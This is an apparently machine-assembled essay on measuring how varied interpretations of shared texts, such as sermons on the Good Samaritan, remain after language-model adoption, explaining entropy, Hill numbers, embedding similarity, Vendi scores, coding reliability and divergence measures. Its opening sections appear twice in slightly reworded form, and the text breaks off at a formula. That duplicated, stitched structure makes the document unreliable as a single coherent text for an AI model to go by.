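# Measuring interpretive diversity before and after AI adoption

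## What interpretive diversity is and what could happen to it

Interpretive diversity is the variety of meanings that a community finds in the texts it shares. An interpretive tradition is a community, such as a church, synagogue, court or school of commentary, that reads the same scriptures or statutes for generations and keeps arguing over what they mean. Many preachers, judges and commentators now write with the help of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late November 2022. Nobody yet knows whether their readings will stay as varied.

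The parable of the Good Samaritan is a convenient small example. In chapter 10 of Luke's Gospel, a lawyer asks Jesus who his neighbor is, and Jesus replies with a story. Robbers leave a man half-dead on the road from Jerusalem to Jericho. A priest walks past him, and then so does a Levite, a member of the clan that assisted in the Temple. Then a Samaritan stops. The Samaritans were a neighboring people whose relations with the Jews were strained.

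Preachers have drawn very different lessons from this parable. The oldest surviving comment is a sermon in which Origen of Alexandria (died around 254) took the Samaritan to be Christ, according to a study guide from Baylor University (2023). Augustine later extended the allegory, making the victim Adam, the robbers the devil and his angels, and the inn the Church. J. C. Ryle, a nineteenth-century Anglican clergyman, thought the parable teaches charity and that hunting for deep allegories in it is "to trifle with Scripture", in a passage that Blessed Hope's *Luke 10:29-37* reproduces. Martin Luther King, in a speech that the Kairos Center (2017) quotes, called helping the victim only "an initial act", because in the end "the whole Jericho road must be transformed".

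Scholars disagree too. In *Who is my neighbour?*, Merz (2023) compares two recent answers. Ruben Zimmermann wants the hearer to identify with the Samaritan, and argues that a person becomes a neighbor by letting someone else's suffering move him to act. Amy-Jill Levine wants the hearer to identify with the injured man in the ditch, whose only help comes from the person he most detests.

Each of these is a reading, which is one interpreter's account of what the text means or requires, with the reasons offered. Describing variety also requires a set of texts to compare, called the pool. Many congregations share a lectionary, a timetable of Bible passages. It assigns this parable to one Sunday every three years, according to Psephizo's *Seven surprising things about the Good Samaritan in Luke 10*, so all the sermons from that day form a natural pool.

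Interpretive diversity is how many different readings are in use in a tradition and how evenly they are spread. Suppose ten preachers use five readings, with two preachers using each. Some years later, six of the ten preach Ryle's lesson in charity, and the other four each preach a different one of the remaining readings. The tradition still has five readings, but its diversity has fallen because they are less evenly spread. Formulas borrowed from ecology combine number and spread into one figure.

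### Four layers at which texts differ

Two sermons on the parable can differ in wording, style, arguments and examples, and reading. Wording is the choice of words, such as "bandaged" or "bound up". Style includes sentence length, tone and the order in which the sermon unfolds. Arguments and examples are the support the preacher offers, such as Levine's appeal to 2 Chronicles 28, an older story in which men of Samaria clothe their captives, set the weak on donkeys and bring them to Jericho. The reading is the interpretation of the parable that all of these are meant to establish.

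Each layer can change while the others stay mostly the same. A preacher who asks a model for fresher synonyms changes only the wording. Moving a sermon's conclusion to its opening changes the style and little else. King changed the examples but kept the same reading when he preached "Loving Your Enemies" again. He told his listeners that "the basic content is the same" and that new experiences had brought new illustrations (*Loving Your Enemies*, Beers and Politics).

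Two texts can also use nearly the same words but interpret a story differently, and this is easier to miss. A sermon might retell the story, cite 2 Chronicles, and close with "so be the one who stops". If the last line were "so let the one you hate pick you up" instead, the sermon would move from Zimmermann's reading to Levine's. A program that compares the two versions word by word would find them nearly identical.

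Most studies of AI and diversity measure wording, style, or arguments and examples. *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2026), an opinion article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, reviews much of this work. It describes studies in which polishing essays and news articles with a model made them more similar in complexity and hid writers' traits, such as age or political affiliation. It also describes experiments in which people who wrote with a model that favored one view of social media moved toward that view. These findings concern expression and opinion, not what a writer takes a shared text to mean.

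*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring interpretive diversity because it separates an essay's main claim from its supporting points. It compares 1,039 essays that people wrote for 195 *New York Times* debates with essays that five models wrote on the same questions. Among essays that defended the same main claim, 41.0% of the human supporting points were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'. So arguments can become less varied even when the conclusion is the same. But a position in a newspaper debate is not quite an interpretation of a shared text. The models also wrote their essays alone, so the figures do not describe AI-assisted text, which a person writes using a model for research, drafting or editing.

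### Whose variety

Variety in a pool can also come from a single author who reads one text differently on different days. Augustine, famous for his allegory of the Good Samaritan, elsewhere used the parable as a plain moral lesson that every human being is a neighbor to every other. In "On Being a Good Neighbor", King focused on the individual conscience rather than on rebuilding the road. A University of San Francisco blog quotes his remark that the Samaritan stopped asking what would happen to himself and asked what would happen to the victim. King kept returning to the story at Ebenezer Baptist Church in Atlanta, in *The Parable of the Good Samaritan* (1966) and *Who Is My Neighbor?* (1968).

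Variety between authors is separate from variety within one author's work, and AI use could raise one while lowering the other. A chatbot may give a pastor who has preached the same point for twenty years a reading she had never considered, which makes her own sermons more varied. If it gives every pastor in town the same suggestion, the town's sermons become more alike. Sourati and colleagues report a similar pattern in creative tasks, where people helped by a model produced more ideas, and more detailed ones, but their ideas resembled other people's more closely.

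Interpretations can also vary between communities. In a hypothetical example, ten graduates from each of two seminaries preach on the parable, choosing among three readings: the allegory, Zimmermann's and Levine's. At the first seminary, five choose the allegory, three Zimmermann's reading and two Levine's; at the second, the numbers are two, five and three. Of the 100 possible pairs with one preacher from each seminary, 69 disagree. If all ten preachers from the first seminary then adopted the allegory and all ten from the second adopted Zimmermann's reading, disagreement within each seminary would vanish, but all 100 pairs would disagree. A study could therefore report either a collapse or an increase in variety, depending on whether it measured disagreement within the seminaries or between them.

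Something like this could happen if communities favor different models. *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (2026) provides a hint of it in a comparison of how several systems answered questions about music in Islamic law. ChatGPT and Gemini more often gave conditional permission, while DeepSeek more often leaned toward prohibition, with greater certainty.

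## What interpretive diversity is and what could happen to it

Interpretive diversity is the variety of meanings that a community finds in the texts it shares. An interpretive tradition is a community, such as a church, synagogue, court or school of commentary, that reads the same scriptures or statutes for generations and keeps arguing over what they mean. Many preachers, judges and commentators now write with the help of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late November 2022. Nobody yet knows whether their readings will remain as varied.

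The parable of the Good Samaritan is a convenient small example. In chapter 10 of Luke's Gospel, a lawyer asks Jesus who his neighbor is, and Jesus replies with a story. Robbers leave a man half-dead on the road from Jerusalem to Jericho. A priest walks past him, and so does a Levite, a member of the clan that assisted in the Temple. Then a Samaritan, from a neighboring people on uneasy terms with the Jews, stops to help.

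Preachers have interpreted the parable of the Good Samaritan in very different ways. In the oldest surviving comment, a sermon, Origen of Alexandria (died around 254) took the Samaritan to be Christ, according to a study guide from Baylor University (2023). Augustine later extended the allegory, making the victim Adam, the robbers the devil and his angels, and the inn the Church. J. C. Ryle, a nineteenth-century Anglican clergyman, rejected such readings because he thought the parable teaches charity and that to hunt for deep allegories in it is "to trifle with Scripture" (quoted in Blessed Hope's *Luke 10:29-37*). Martin Luther King, in a speech quoted by the Kairos Center (2017), called helping the victim only "an initial act", because in the end "the whole Jericho road must be transformed".

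Scholars disagree too. Merz (2023), in *Who is my neighbour?*, compares two recent answers. Ruben Zimmermann wants the hearer to identify with the Samaritan. In his reading, a person becomes a neighbor by letting someone else's suffering move him to act. Amy-Jill Levine has the hearer identify with the man in the ditch, whose only help comes from the person he most detests.

Each of these is a reading, one interpreter's account of what the text means or requires, with the reasons offered. Describing variety also requires a set of texts to compare, called the pool. The lectionary, a timetable of Bible passages that many congregations share, assigns this parable to one Sunday every third year, so all the sermons given that day form a natural pool. *Seven surprising things about the Good Samaritan in Luke 10*, from Psephizo, was written for that Sunday.

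Interpretive diversity is how many different readings a tradition uses and how evenly they are spread. Suppose ten preachers use five readings, with two preachers using each. Some years later, six of them preach Ryle's lesson in charity, and one preacher uses each of the other four readings. The tradition still has five readings, but its diversity has fallen because they are less evenly spread. Formulas borrowed from ecology combine number and evenness into one figure.

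### Four layers at which texts differ

Two sermons on the parable can differ in wording, style, arguments and examples, and reading. Wording differs when one preacher says "bandaged" and another says "bound up". Style covers sentence length, tone and the order in which the sermon unfolds. Arguments and examples support the reading, as when Levine cites 2 Chronicles 28, an older story in which men of Samaria clothe their captives, set the weak on donkeys and bring them to Jericho. The reading is the sermon's conclusion about what the parable means.

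Each layer can change while the others stay mostly the same. A preacher who asks a model for fresher synonyms changes only the wording. Moving a sermon's conclusion to its opening changes the style and little else. King changed the examples but kept the reading when he preached "Loving Your Enemies" again. He told his listeners that "the basic content is the same" and that new experiences had brought new illustrations (Beers and Politics, *Loving Your Enemies*).

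Two texts can also share nearly all their wording but differ in interpretation, which is easier to miss. A sermon might retell the story, cite 2 Chronicles, and close with "so be the one who stops", which follows Zimmermann's reading. If the last line were changed to "so let the one you hate pick you up", the sermon would follow Levine's reading instead, but a program that compares the two versions word by word would find them nearly identical.

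Most studies of AI and diversity measure wording, style, or arguments and examples. *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2026), an opinion article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, reviews much of this work. It describes research in which polishing by a model made essays and news articles more alike in complexity and hid traits of their writers, such as age or political affiliation. It also describes experiments in which people who wrote alongside an opinionated model moved toward the model's opinion of social media. These findings concern expression and opinion, not what a writer takes a shared text to mean.

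*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring interpretive diversity because it separates an essay's main claim from its supporting points. The study compared 1,039 essays that people had written for 195 *New York Times* debates with essays by five models on the same questions. Among essays that defended the same main claim, 41.0% of the human supporting points were unique, against 9.1% of the models'. So supporting points can become less varied even when the main claim stays the same. But taking a position in a newspaper debate is not quite the same as interpreting a shared text. The models also wrote their essays alone, so the figures do not describe AI-assisted text, which a person writes using a model for research, drafting or editing.

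### Whose variety

A single author may read one text differently on different days. Augustine is famous for reading the parable as an allegory, but elsewhere he used it as a plain moral lesson that every human being is a neighbor to every other. King's "On Being a Good Neighbor" focuses on the individual conscience rather than on rebuilding the road. A University of San Francisco blog quotes his remark that the priest and the Levite asked what would happen to themselves, while the Samaritan asked what would happen to the victim. King returned to the story at Ebenezer Baptist Church in Atlanta in *The Parable of the Good Samaritan* (1966) and *Who Is My Neighbor?* (1968).

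Variety between authors is separate from variety within one author's work, and AI use could push the two in opposite directions. A chatbot may give a pastor who has preached the same point for twenty years a reading she had never considered, which makes her own work more varied. But if every pastor in town gets the same suggestion, the town's sermons become more alike. Sourati and colleagues report a similar pattern in creative tasks, where people using a model produced more ideas, and more detailed ones, but their ideas were more like other people's.

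Interpretations can also vary between communities. Suppose two seminaries each have ten graduates who preach on the parable, using one of three readings: the allegory, Zimmermann's or Levine's. The preachers from the first seminary divide five, three and two, and those from the second divide two, five and three. Of the hundred possible pairs with one preacher from each seminary, 69 disagree. If all ten from the first seminary then adopted the allegory and all ten from the second adopted Zimmermann's reading, disagreement within each seminary would vanish, but all hundred pairs across the two would disagree. Measuring only within the seminaries would show a collapse in diversity, while measuring only between them would show an increase.

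Something like this could happen if communities favor different models. On questions about music in Islamic law, *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and Gemini more often gave conditional permission, while DeepSeek leaned toward prohibition and expressed more certainty.

### Two outcomes and the case for each

Homogenization means that the texts or readings in a pool become more alike. Slow homogenization would be a small, lasting decline in interpretive diversity that builds up over years. Readers would not notice a loss of 2% a year, but it would remove about a third of the diversity in twenty years. Resilience would mean that diversity stays level under AI use, or dips while people get used to the tools and then recovers. Slow homogenization and resilience may look the same in any single year.

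The main reason to expect slow homogenization is that many writers now draw on the same few models. Sourati and colleagues describe the mechanism. A model learns by predicting the next word across an enormous body of text, so it reproduces common patterns better than rare ones. Developers then tune it on human ratings, which narrows its output further. Hundreds of millions of people use these few systems, and many accept a continuation that seems good enough instead of writing their own. What they publish can become training data for later models. Earlier preachers also relied on commentaries, but not all on the same one, so they had different blind spots.

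*Technohybridism* (2026) treats a community's stock of meanings as a collective resource that people can deplete without intending to. For example, a tired pastor acts reasonably in accepting a decent AI-written paragraph for a sermon on Saturday night, but if ten thousand pastors accept much the same paragraph, the range of interpretations may narrow.

Kim and colleagues give some reason to doubt that competition between AI companies would protect interpretive diversity. Their five models came from different developers, yet only 3.4% of the models' main arguments were unique within a debate, compared with 65.3% of the human ones. Asking the models for deliberately varied answers helped, and together they then recovered 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made, but only 67.8% of those that a single person had made. Whether readings behave like arguments is an open question, but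 if they do, minority readings would be lost first. *Human-AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (2026) argues that typical use of language models already misses material of this kind, including dissenting legal opinions and minority theological views. A participant in *Generative AI Alignment with Hinduism's Theological Plurality and Sacred Representation* (2026) complained that AI, when it translates or explains scripture, "often chooses one interpretation and presents it as definitive".

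All of this concerns what models produce or what people do with them over a short time. Sourati and colleagues list the lack of long-run studies among their open questions.

One argument that interpretive diversity is resilient is that different readings come from different communities. The American legal philosopher Robert Cover argued that communities, including religious ones, keep generating their own legal meanings, many of them incompatible, and that the state tends to suppress these meanings. On this view, people disagree because their communities live by different commitments, and a shared writing tool doesn't change those commitments.

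Many traditions also reward disagreement outright. Clients pay lawyers to find the reading that the other side would rather ignore. The Jüdische Gemeinde Dresden, the city's Jewish community, describes the Talmud as a record of perpetual debate in which the question often remains open, though it fears that chatbots will smooth the friction away. Jewish students learn to read by arguing over a text in pairs, and Rabbi Daniel Bogard of St. Louis explains in Michigan Public's *We asked clergy if they use AI to help write sermons*, a story that NPR and Religion News Service produced together, that he now argues with AI in the same spirit. An essay in Public Discourse (2026) denies that authority in Judaism simply follows mastery of texts, which would deprive a chatbot's consensus answer of any special standing. (A rabbi could still borrow the answer and lend it his own.)

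Old readings also stay in print, sometimes because their opponents repeat them. A contributor to a collection on the parables from Baylor University (2023) first met Augustine's allegory as a college student, in a book by C. H. Dodd, while his teachers were training him to reject it. Ryan (2021), in *Revisiting the Parable of the Good Samaritan*, finds the allegory still alive in popular piety, despite a consensus among critical scholars that the Samaritan is not Jesus. This kind of reading has lasted nearly eighteen centuries. In the story that Michigan Public carried, Beth Singler, an anthropologist of religion at the University of Zurich, says that religions have always engaged with new technology and that Europeans first used the printing press for religious texts.

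Sourati and colleagues think the history does not carry over very far to AI, because books and schools spread ideas that each person still had to absorb and adapt, whereas a model composes the reasoning for its user. An allegory that survives in libraries but that nobody preaches adds nothing to interpretive diversity, so the survival of old books is better evidence that a tradition could recover from a dip in diversity than that it will avoid one. Durable institutions can also preserve a narrowing of interpretations as easily as a disagreement. *Technohybridism* gives schools and courts particular responsibility because what they take up tends to last.

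### Why the baseline must predate late 2022

Variety was already changing before ChatGPT. Sourati and colleagues note that global communication had been shrinking linguistic and cognitive differences for some time. Psephizo warns that many preachers given the Good Samaritan will fall back on the stock lesson that Jesus wants people to do good to others. Near-identical sermons from 2026 would therefore not be enough to show that AI had reduced variety. Researchers would also need to know how similar such sermons were before, and whether they were already becoming more similar. Texts written after late 2022 can't provide that baseline, because nobody can reliably identify which ones were AI-assisted.

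The lectionary's three-year cycle helps with the comparison, because it brought the parable round in July 2019, July 2022 and July 2025, and the 2022 round came less than five months before ChatGPT's release. The baseline has to cover several earlier rounds, since a single one would give a level but no trend. For law, Steph Swierenga proposed something similar in a reader comment on Slaw's *Resisting the Echo Chamber*, a column on judges who draft with AI. The proposal was to track the range of authorities that judges cite and the similarity of their decisions, and compare both with the years before AI drafting. Those two series would detect changes in arguments and wording but would not directly measure judges' readings of the law.

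### When less variety is no loss

People expect courts to decide like cases alike. If two judges read the same clause in opposite ways, the outcome depends on which judge hears the case, and lawyers have long had tools to prevent that. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the canons of construction, the standard rules for reading statutes, as constraints on a judge's discretion. The Slaw column accepts that some conformity in judgments is good but argues that the common law grows because different judges reason in different ways. These positions are compatible because a legal system can want the same result in like cases and still benefit from varied arguments for it. The column objects to convergence that comes from a model's defaults rather than from the considered judgment of judges.

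Religious traditions also have readings that many of their own scholars would be glad to lose. For centuries Christian preachers explained that the priest and the Levite passed by for fear of touching a corpse, which made the parable a victory of Christian compassion over Jewish law. Ryan objects that the man is not dead, and that the rule in Leviticus about corpses binds only priests, so it cannot explain why the Levite passes by too. The priest is also walking away from Jerusalem, so he has no Temple service to stay pure for. Merz accepts that a parable can have several good interpretations but flatly rejects this one. If preachers dropped it, the interpretive diversity of their sermons would fall as much as if they had dropped an equally common reading such as King's, so a report that counts readings also has to list which ones they are.

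## How the variety of readings in a set of texts is measured

Researchers measure the variety in a set of texts in three main ways. They can count the words the texts share. They can compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns so that similar texts get similar numbers. They can also have people or a language model label each text with the reading it defends, then count the labels. The first two methods take less work, but they can at best approximate the variety calculated from the labels, because only the labels describe readings directly.

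### The effective number of readings

In an invented example, ten preachers give sermons on the Good Samaritan on the same Sunday. Four preach Ryle's lesson in charity, three preach the allegory in which the Samaritan is Christ, two preach Zimmermann's reading and one preaches Levine's. When the parable comes up again three years later, seven preach charity and the other three readings have one preacher each. There are four readings both times, so a plain count doesn't show that more of the preachers now share one reading.

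Shannon entropy, a formula from information theory, takes the shares into account. If *p*ᵢ is the share of sermons that use reading *i*, the entropy is

$$E = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy measures how uncertain a listener would be about the reading before hearing a sermon picked at random. It is zero if everyone preaches the same reading. For the ten sermons, entropy falls from 1.28 to 0.94.

Those two figures are hard to interpret. Jost explains why in *Entropy and diversity*. A community with sixteen equally common species is surely twice as diverse as one with eight, but their entropies (with logarithms to base 2) are 4 and 3. He recommends reporting the number of equally common species that would produce the same entropy, which is *e* raised to the power *E*. For the sermons, this effective number of readings falls from about 3.6 to 2.6, so the ten preachers have lost 29% of their interpretive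 diversity, although no reading has disappeared.

The effective number belongs to a family of measures that ecologists call Hill numbers:

$$D_q = \left(\sum_i p_i^{\,q}\right)^{1/(1-q)}$$

The order *q* sets how much weight common readings get. At order 0 every reading has the same weight, and the formula gives the number of different readings. At order 1 each reading is weighted by its share. The formula is undefined there, but its limit is the exponential of the entropy. At order 2 the result is one divided by the sum of the squared shares, which gives common readings more weight than their shares. At infinite order only the most common reading matters.

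| Hill number | Split 4, 3, 2, 1 | Split 7, 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Order 0 (plain count) | 4 | 4 |
| Order 1 (effective number of readings) | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Order 2 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| Infinite order | 2.5 | 1.4 |

The best order depends on the kind of loss the researcher wants to detect. Suppose that, instead of the drift toward charity, the one preacher who gave Levine's reading had switched to Zimmermann's, leaving a split of 4, 3 and 3. The plain count would have fallen by 25%, the effective number by 17% and the order-2 number by only 12%. Low orders are better for detecting the loss of minority readings, and high orders are better for detecting when one reading comes to dominate a tradition.

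Low-order measures also depend more on the number of sermons collected. A reading that 1% of preachers use has a 37% chance of not appearing in a random sample of 100 sermons. A larger sample would probably include it, and the count would go up without any change in what people preach, so researchers have to compare samples of the same size.

### Counting words

Lexical measures need only the text. The simplest is the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. "So let the one you hate pick you up" has nine words, eight of them different, so its ratio is 0.89. The ratio falls as a text gets longer, because words such as "the" are repeated.

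MTLD, the measure of textual lexical diversity, largely corrects for the effect of text length on the ratio of different words to total words. A program moves through the text and updates the ratio at each word until it drops to a fixed level, usually 0.72, then starts again from the next word. The score is the average number of words per stretch, so a text that often repeats words within a short space gets a low score.

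Both scores describe one text at a time, which limits their use for a set of texts. If ten preachers read out the same richly worded sermon, each copy would get a high MTLD, so the average would be high too. Researchers have to compare the texts with one another to detect the copying.

One way is to look for shared word sequences. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) pooled the essays from each experimental group and divided the number of different sequences by the total number. The result depends heavily on sequence length. In the essays that people wrote without AI, it was 0.119 for single words and 0.991 for five-word sequences, since writers reuse words constantly but seldom reuse five in a row. A fall in the five-word figure therefore mostly indicates that stock phrases are spreading.

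Padmakumar and He also used Rouge-L to compare each essay with every other essay on the same topic, and averaged the scores. Rouge-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, and compares its length with the length of the texts. A score of 1 means the wording is identical.

Two texts can have a high score and still disagree. The two sermons described earlier differ only in the last line, which switches from Zimmermann's reading to Levine's. If each were about 1,500 words long, their Rouge-L score would be 0.997. Sermons by two preachers who each defended Levine's reading in their own words would score far lower. Lexical measures describe wording and, when they use long sequences, a little of the style.

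### Comparing embeddings

An embedding model takes in a text and puts out a list of numbers, often several hundred of them. The list works like an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. Once every arrow has length 1, the similarity of two texts is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, known as the cosine. It is 1 for arrows that point the same way and 0 for arrows at right angles. Mean pairwise similarity, *H*, is the average over all pairs in the pool. For *n* texts with embeddings *x*₁ to *x*ₙ,

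$$H = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} x_i \cdot x_j$$

A higher *H* means a less varied pool.

Some studies instead report how far the texts lie from the group centroid, which is the average of all their embeddings. This measure mostly repeats the information in *H*. Liu and Shu (2026) point out in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* that *H* is, apart from a small correction, the squared length of the average embedding. This length is shorter when the embeddings point in different directions, because they partly cancel out. The mean squared distance from the centroid is therefore (1 − *H*)(*n* − 1)/*n*, so a rise in *H* and a fall in this distance are the same finding.

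A value of *H* also means little by itself, because it depends on the embedding model. Liu and Shu compared random pairs of Reddit comments under three models and got average similarities of 0.92, 0.52 and 0.11. An *H* of 0.9 therefore doesn't show that a pool of sermons is homogeneous. Only comparisons under the same model are informative, and even these can mislead if the texts have changed in length or topic.

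In *The Vendi Score*, Friedman and Dieng (2022) raise a different objection to average similarity, that it becomes less sensitive as a pool becomes more varied. Suppose all the readings in a large pool are equally common, and two texts have similarity 1 if they share a reading and 0 if they don't. Going from two readings to four lowers *H* from about 0.50 to 0.25, but going from sixteen to thirty-two, also a doubling, lowers it only from about 0.06 to 0.03.

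Their alternative, the Vendi score, doubles in both cases. To compute it, a researcher puts the similarities into a table with one row and one column per text, divides every entry by *n*, and finds the table's eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ. These are *n* numbers that add up to 1. Each one is the share of the pool that lies along one of *n* independent directions. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

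$$V = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

It runs from 1, when all the texts are identical, to *n*, when no two have anything in common.

The Vendi score uses the formula for the effective number of readings, with eigenvalues in place of shares. Pasarkar and Dieng (2023), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, prove that the two measures are equal if every pair in the same class has similarity 1 and every other pair has 0, because the nonzero eigenvalues are then the shares of the classes. For the ten sermons before the drift, those eigenvalues would be 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the Vendi score would be 3.6. Pasarkar and Dieng also define Vendi scores of other orders, which match the other Hill numbers. In one of their test pools, which contained four classes of very unequal size, the original score was about 3, and scores of lower orders were more accurate.

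Real embeddings of sermons are far from this ideal, because all the sermons on one passage retell the same story. Suppose that twelve sermons divide evenly among four readings, and that the similarity is 1 within a reading but still 0.8 between readings. The Vendi score is then 1.8 rather than 4. Suppose that twelve other sermons all defend a single reading, but differ enough in wording and illustrations that every pair has a similarity of 0.8. Their score is 2.5, so the measure ranks the pool with one reading as more diverse than the pool with four.

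Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 measures of this kind. They built series of datasets, each with 10,000 items, varying only the number of categories, how evenly the items were spread, or how far apart the categories lay. They then checked whether each measure ranked the datasets correctly. Mean pairwise distance, which is one minus *H*, did well on simulated data, but its average correlation with the correct order fell by about half on sentences from Wikipedia, and they advise against using it. For general purposes, they recommend Graph Entropy, which links the embeddings into a network and summarizes its structure, followed by the Vendi score.

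For sermons I would put less weight on the ranking than on two other results.

None of the 21 measures responded to number, evenness or distance alone, so a fall in a score doesn't show which of them changed. When Su and colleagues switched to an embedding model that specializes in style, the measures no longer captured differences in meaning. With one of the other embedding models, even mean pairwise distance did reasonably well on number and evenness. The ranking may not hold for sermons, because the test used single sentences sorted by topic, whereas sermons are long and those in a pool share a topic.

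Depending on the model, embedding measures reflect a mix of wording, style, arguments and examples. The readings in the texts also affect the score, but nobody can tell how much from the score alone.

### Extracting key points and coding readings

Coded measures begin with a judgment about what each text argues. Padmakumar and He had a language model, GPT-3.5, summarize every essay as a list of key points, about seven per essay. A clustering program then merged points with enough overlap in wording, and they divided the number of clusters by the number of points to get the share of unique key points. The slides for their conference talk, *Does Writing With Language Models (LLMs) Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2024), give an example with two essays on teaching mindfulness and meditation to students. The essays contain six points in total, and two pairs match, which leaves four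 clusters and a share of 4/6, or 0.67.

One of the matching pairs is questionable. The first point is that the practices help with stress and emotional regulation. The second is that lessons should focus on the science behind the practices, as well as on stress and emotional regulation. One describes a benefit and the other gives teaching advice, but they were apparently clustered together because they mention the same things. The share of unique points also depends heavily on the cut-off for merging. For the essays that people wrote alone, it was 0.98 at a strict setting and 0.54 at a loose one. The share also tends to fall as a pool grows, since later essays repeat points from earlier ones.

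Key points cover a text's arguments and examples, and texts that share these can still differ in their readings. Two preachers can both cite the men of Samaria in 2 Chronicles but disagree about whom the hearer should identify with. To count readings, someone has to decide which reading each sermon defends.

Coders make that decision with a codebook, a document that defines each reading, quotes typical passages and gives rules for hard cases. A codebook for the Good Samaritan would need a rule for telling Zimmermann's reading from Ryle's, because sermons on either may end with a call to help. It might reserve Zimmermann's code for sermons in which compassion makes the helper a neighbor. It would also need a rule for sermons that combine two readings, and an "other" code so that coders don't have to force new readings into existing categories.

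A finer codebook produces a higher effective number. Jost notes that splitting every species into two equal groups doubles any Hill number, and the same is true of readings. The effective number therefore depends partly on the codebook, but the proportional change can stay the same. If every reading in the ten-sermon example split evenly in two, the figures would be 7.2 and 5.1 instead of 3.6 and 2.6, and the fall would still be 29%. The comparison is only valid if the coders use the same codebook for every year.

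Two people then code the same sermons separately. The percentage on which they agree is too generous, because coders who both use the commonest label a lot will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa subtracts the luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the share of sermons on which the coders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

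In a before-and-after study, kappa can fall even when coders agree as often as before, because agreement by luck rises when one label dominates. Suppose that two coders agree on 80% of sermons both times. When the readings split 4, 3, 2, 1 across four labels, agreement by luck is 30% and kappa is 0.71. When they split 7, 1, 1, 1, agreement by luck is 52% and kappa drops to 0.58. Ideally, the coders shouldn't know when a sermon was written or whether its author used AI, since a coder who expects convergence may find it.

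Coding by hand is slow, so some researchers use a language model instead. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to assess 6,875 essays on six structural features. Whether variety rose or fell with AI help depended on the feature measured. The variance in how the essays' parts fit together fell by 70–78%, but the number of perspectives they considered became more varied.

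Inoshita and colleagues ran the assessment three times and found little variation between runs, which shows that the model was consistent but not that it was right. A model that mistakes Levine's reading for a plain lesson in charity may do so in every run. Inoshita and colleagues also review evidence that models used to grade texts tend to favor long answers, predictable prose and model-generated text. To limit this problem, they compared the spread of scores between groups instead of the scores themselves. This helps if the bias is the same in every group. But if a model codes AI-assisted sermons differently from unaided ones, its errors will change as more preachers adopt AI, and that change could be mistaken for a change in the readings.

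Models may also miss rare readings when they code texts, as they plausibly could if they reproduce common interpretations better than rare ones when they write. Such mistakes would barely lower overall agreement with a human coder. If five sermons in a hundred follow Levine and the model codes all five as charity, it can still agree with the human on the other 95. But in the ten-sermon example, one such mistake changes the counts from 4, 3, 2, 1 to 5, 3, 2 and lowers the effective number from 3.6 to 2.8, about three-quarters of the fall that the real change produced.

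A proper check therefore needs a human-coded sample with plenty of examples of the rare readings. Researchers can then report, for each reading, the proportion of sermons containing it that the model identified, separately for texts from before and after AI adoption.

### Distance between communities

Once researchers have coded the sermons, they can also measure how much two communities differ. In the earlier example, preachers at one seminary initially split 5, 3 and 2 across three readings, and preachers at the other split 2, 5 and 3. Later, all the preachers at each seminary gave the same reading, but it differed from the other seminary's, so there was no disagreement within the seminaries and complete disagreement between them.

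The Jensen-Shannon divergence puts a figure on the second part of that change. It is the entropy of the two communities pooled together, minus the average of their separate entropies:

$$JS(P,Q) = E\left(\frac{P+Q}{2}\right) - \frac{E(P)+E(Q)}{2}$$

*P* and *Q* are the shares of the readings in each community. If the shares are the same, pooling adds no uncertainty and the divergence is 0. If the communities have no reading in common, the divergence reaches its maximum of 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. For the seminaries, it rises from 0.05 to 0.69.

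Jost shows how this relates to the effective number. The exponential of the average entropy is the diversity within communities, the exponential of the divergence is the diversity between them, and their product is the diversity of the whole pool. At first, each seminary has 2.8 effective readings and there are 1.05 effective communities, so the pool has 2.9 effective readings. Afterwards, each seminary has 1 effective reading and there are 2 effective communities, so the pool has 2. A study that measured only the whole pool would report a loss of about a third and miss that each seminary had lost all its internal variety.

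Taking the exponential of entropy can change the conclusion of a comparison. Jost imagines two bird communities, one in Costa Rica and one in Indonesia, each with fifty equally common species and none in common. Their average entropy is 85% of the pooled entropy, which suggests that the communities are very similar. With effective numbers, the ratio is 50%, the lowest possible value for two communities of equal weight.

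Small samples make communities look more different than they are. Two groups of ten preachers drawn at random from a single community with three readings would have an average divergence of roughly 0.05, so the seminaries' starting figure could easily be due to chance. Researchers can test for this by shuffling the sermons between the two communities many times and checking how often the shuffled divergence is at least as large as the real one.

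The same formula can compare a community with its own past. If the number of sermons giving each of the four readings had changed from 4, 3, 2, 1 to 1, 2, 3, 4, the least popular reading would have become the most popular. The effective number would be 3.6 in both years, but the divergence between them would be 0.11.

### Whether new readings appear and last

A tradition might also keep a steady effective number for years while producing nothing new. Barron, Huang and colleagues (2017), in *Individuals, Institutions, and Innovation in the Debates of the French Revolution*, developed a way to track new material over time. They studied more than 40,000 speeches from the Revolution's first parliament. A topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, described each speech as a mixture of 100 topics. They then measured how surprising each mixture was to someone used to an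 earlier one, with a formula called the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

$$KL(s \,|\, r) = \sum_i s_i \log_2 \frac{s_i}{r_i}$$

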